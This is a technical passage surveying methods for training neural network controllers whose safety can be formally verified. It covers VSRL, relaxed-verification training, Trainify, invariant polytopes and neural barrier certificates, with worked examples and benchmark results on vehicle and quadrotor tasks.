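In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train controllers directly on whether the bounds touch unsafe states, which a penalty on width does not measure. They also split the starting states during training. The controllers learn by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a controller to collect as much reward as possible. They model the system as a ReLU network, so a verifier can bound many steps of controller and system as one deep network.

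The method, called VSRL, starts from a controller that has already had ordinary safety training and works as follows:

1. Divide the starting region into a grid of cells. Cut first along the variables that appear in the safety rules, such as position and angle, and prefer the cuts that the gradient of the safety cost favours.
2. In stage k, bound the states that the system can reach from each cell after k steps, and collect the cells whose bounds touch an unsafe region. The method can also split cells further here.
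3. Train on the reward and on a safety cost for the collected cells, until no bound touches an unsafe region or the stage runs out of attempts.
4. Store the cells whose bounds came close to an unsafe region, together with the step number, and include them in all later training.
5. Move on to stage k + 1.

The stored cells are needed because a change that makes step 30 safe can make step 12 unsafe again.

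If the state must avoid the interval [a, b] and the computed bounds are [l, u], the safety cost is

max(0, u − a) · max(0, b − l)

For an obstacle from 2 to 3 and bounds from 2.2 to 2.4, the cost is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. Moving the bounds left lowers the cost, so the gradient gives the direction of the shorter way out even though the bounds lie entirely inside the obstacle. The volume penalty for the wall-avoiding robot gave no direction in that situation.

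Bounding 50 steps as a single network would take too much memory. VSRL therefore bounds several steps jointly, encloses the result in a box and starts the next group of steps from that box. The gradient passes only through the last group. In the rotating example, boxing after every second step would have been exact. For a lane-following car with a horizon of 20 steps, this method cut the time for 20 training epochs on one cell from 186 to 25 seconds.

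Wu and colleagues often could not prove a single controller safe from every starting state. They group the cells of the starting region where the proof failed by the safety rule the controller might break, such as avoiding a particular obstacle, and train an adjusted copy of the controller for each group. The starting state then determines which copy runs. For the quadrotor in three dimensions, a single controller was provably safe from 74.7 per cent of the starting region, and using several controllers raised this to 100 per cent.

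The table compares VSRL with six other methods for safe reinforcement learning. The horizon is the largest number of steps for which the verifier proved safety from every starting state. The best horizon and best reward among the other six may come from different methods.

| Task | State variables | VSRL: proved steps | Others: most proved steps | VSRL: reward | Others: best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
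| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 214 | 383 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 401 | 393 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 401 | 411 |
| Quadrotor in a plane, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 364 | 374 |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 122 | 145 |

The reward falls by 44 per cent in lane following and by 16 per cent for the last quadrotor, although rewards on that task vary a lot between runs. It hardly changes in the other tasks.

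The tenfold gain in lane following looks less impressive because the competing method with the highest reward was provably safe for all 80 steps from 99.8 per cent of the starting region. Only the other 0.2 per cent limited its horizon to seven steps. VSRL covered that remainder, but its reward was almost 50 per cent lower. The quadrotor results are stronger, since most of the other methods could not be proved safe from any part of the starting region over the full horizon.

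The proof for the last quadrotor covers only the first 3 per cent of a full 500-step run. Wu and colleagues also simulated full runs from ten million starting states for each task and found no violations, but this doesn't prove that every other starting state is safe.

### Training for a fast verifier

VSRL relies on a strong verifier. In *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification*, Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) instead train controllers that a fast, loose verifier can verify, so that a robot could check its own safety while it moves. They run CROWN one step at a time and put a new box around the state after every step, which causes the wrapping effect. They don't split the starting set.

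Their loss uses no reward or recorded actions, only terms computed from the boxes, including the distance from each box's centre to the goal, the overlap with obstacles and the volume of the boxes. On a simulated unicycle (a vehicle that drives forwards and turns), increasing the weight on the volume term from 0.05 to 4 made the computed boxes much tighter and left the vehicle's behaviour almost identical. Some of the boxes' growth over time can therefore be avoided with almost no change in behaviour, at least on this task.

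The method kept the boxes clear of obstacles for 24 steps with the unicycle and 20 steps with a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. Chaudhury and colleagues expect controllers trained this way to depend less on splitting, but have not tested this. They show individual examples and don't report success rates or measure losses in performance. The loss only penalises overlap with obstacles, so training does not guarantee safety and the boxes need to be checked afterwards.

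One experiment added a loss term that penalises changes in the box from one step to the next. After training, the box for step 23 lay inside the box for step 22. Box 23 contains every state the system can reach from box 22 in one step, so the system cannot leave box 22 once it is inside. The proof over 23 steps therefore holds for all later steps too. However, the box is imprecise. It is 5.5 units long and 1.0 wide, while the goal region is a square with sides of 1.

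### One action for each cell

Part of the growth comes from bounding the network, since the controller may output different actions across a cell. *Trainify* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2022) removes this source of growth by giving the network the limits of the cell as its input instead of the exact state. The controller then takes the same action everywhere in the cell. An ordinary evaluation of the network gives that action, so the verifier only has to bound the motion of the system.

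Training starts with coarse cells. The verifier works out which cells the system can reach from each cell and searches this map for a violation of the safety rules. If it finds one, Trainify splits the cells involved and resumes training on the finer cells. This process repeats until the verifier proves that the system satisfies all the rules.

Splitting here also gives the controller more freedom. Suppose a robot on a line must stay between 0 and 4 and approach a goal at 2. If the whole range is one cell, the controller must use the same move at every position, and the only safe choice is to stand still, because any other move would take the robot out of range if it started near one of the ends. With a cut at 2, the controller can move the robot half a unit right in the left cell and half a unit left in the right cell. The robot's next position then lies between 0.5 and 3.5.

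In exchange, the controller's actions jump at the borders between cells. The map still enlarges the reachable set at every step, because a whole cell counts as reachable if the system can reach any part of it. Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on six classic control tasks and reported rewards comparable to those of ordinary training.

### Sets that the system never leaves

If the motion points inwards everywhere on the boundary of a set, a system that starts inside the set can never leave it. Proving this doesn't require following the system over a time horizon, so approximation errors don't accumulate from step to step. It also requires bounds only for states on the boundary, whereas CT-BaB has to check its stability condition throughout a box of states.

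For many systems the set cannot be a box. Let x₁ be the position of an object and x₂ its velocity, both between −1 and 1, with a controller that sets the force. At the corner where both are 1, the object is moving outwards, and no force can change its velocity instantly. Harapanahalli and Coogan (2026), in *Certified Robust Invariant Polytope Training in Neural Controlled ODEs*, therefore use polytopes, which can have slanted sides. In their example the extra condition is that x₁ + x₂ must also lie between −1 and 1, and the force is −2x₁ − 3x₂. By symmetry it is enough to check three sides:

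| Side | Rate of change that must not be positive | Its range on that side |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | x₂ | −1 to 0 (the extra condition rules out positive x₂) |
| x₂ = 1 | −2x₁ − 3 | −3 to −1 |
| x₁ + x₂ = 1 | −2(x₁ + x₂) | −2 |

Harapanahalli and Coogan check such a set with interval methods by treating x₁ + x₂ as a third variable, which turns the polytope into part of a box. Intervals alone don't capture how the three variables are related, so they would allow x₂ = 1 on the side x₁ = 1. The method therefore uses the relation to narrow the intervals on each side before it bounds the motion. The original state can be recovered from the three variables in several ways. These agree on all actual states but give different interval bounds, so the method also selects among them during training.

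The training loss adds up how fast the bounds allow the system to move outwards across each side. If the bounds allow no outward motion across any side, the controller is certified without a separate verifier. Harapanahalli and Coogan trained a controller for a line of vehicles, each of which responds to its commands with an error of up to 10 per cent. Training took 43 seconds for 4 vehicles (8 state variables) and about 25 minutes for 28 vehicles (56 state variables). By comparison, cutting each of the 56 variables once would give 2⁵⁶ cells.

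The main drawback is that the certified set is smaller. On a model of a Segway with three state variables, training took 150 seconds, compared with 2,758 for an earlier method, FI-ODE, but the certified set had about a hundredth of the volume, making it roughly a fifth as wide in each direction. One likely reason is that the user has to fix the polytope in advance, while FI-ODE can shape its set during training. The Segway also required splitting the ranges of eleven model parameters, each of which could be off by 2 per cent. Halving each range gave 2,048 combinations to bound.

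Staying in a set is also a weaker property than reaching a goal. The vehicles only had to stay within their limits, and the guarantee does not cover those that start outside the polytope.

### Learning the boundary

A barrier certificate lets training find the shape of the boundary. It is a function B of the state that meets three conditions:

- B is positive at every unsafe state.
- B is zero or negative at every starting state.
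- Wherever B is zero, the motion of the system makes B fall.

The system would have to cross the surface B = 0 with B increasing to get from a starting state to an unsafe one, and the last condition rules this out. For example, if x changes at rate −x, starts between −0.5 and 0.5 and must not reach 1 or −1, then B(x) = x² − 0.5 is a barrier certificate. B is zero at x ≈ ±0.71, where it changes at rate −2x² = −1.

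Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, train a network to be the barrier certificate B. They bound each condition on B with zonotopes, as in the set-based training of classifiers, and use the sum of the violations as the loss. A loss of zero proves that the system is safe.

The last condition is the hardest to bound, because the surface B = 0 moves whenever the weights change. At every training step, the method recursively splits the state space into new cells, discards those where the bounds rule out B = 0, and checks the condition on the rest. ART and CT-BaB instead keep their cells from one training step to the next.

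The number of rounds of splitting can determine whether training succeeds. On a system with three state variables and a network with one hidden layer, training failed in all ten runs with one round of splitting and succeeded in all ten with two. Finer splitting did not help every network, and the best settings differed between systems.

The method succeeded in every run on 13 test systems with two to nine state variables, using settings chosen for each system. On an eight-variable system, it averaged 1.0 second, while FOSSIL, a tool that alternates between training and verification, averaged 47.7 seconds and succeeded in only 80 per cent of its runs. FOSSIL was faster on a two-variable system with an exponential term, taking 0.1 seconds against 19.0.

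Kranzlmüller and colleagues train only the certificate, not a controller, and keep the system fixed. If the system is unsafe, no certificate exists and the loss cannot reach zero, but a failed run is not enough to tell whether the system, the network or the bounds are at fault. VSRL and the polytope method can change the controller's behaviour until a proof succeeds, so they are more useful for designing a controller than for checking an existing one.
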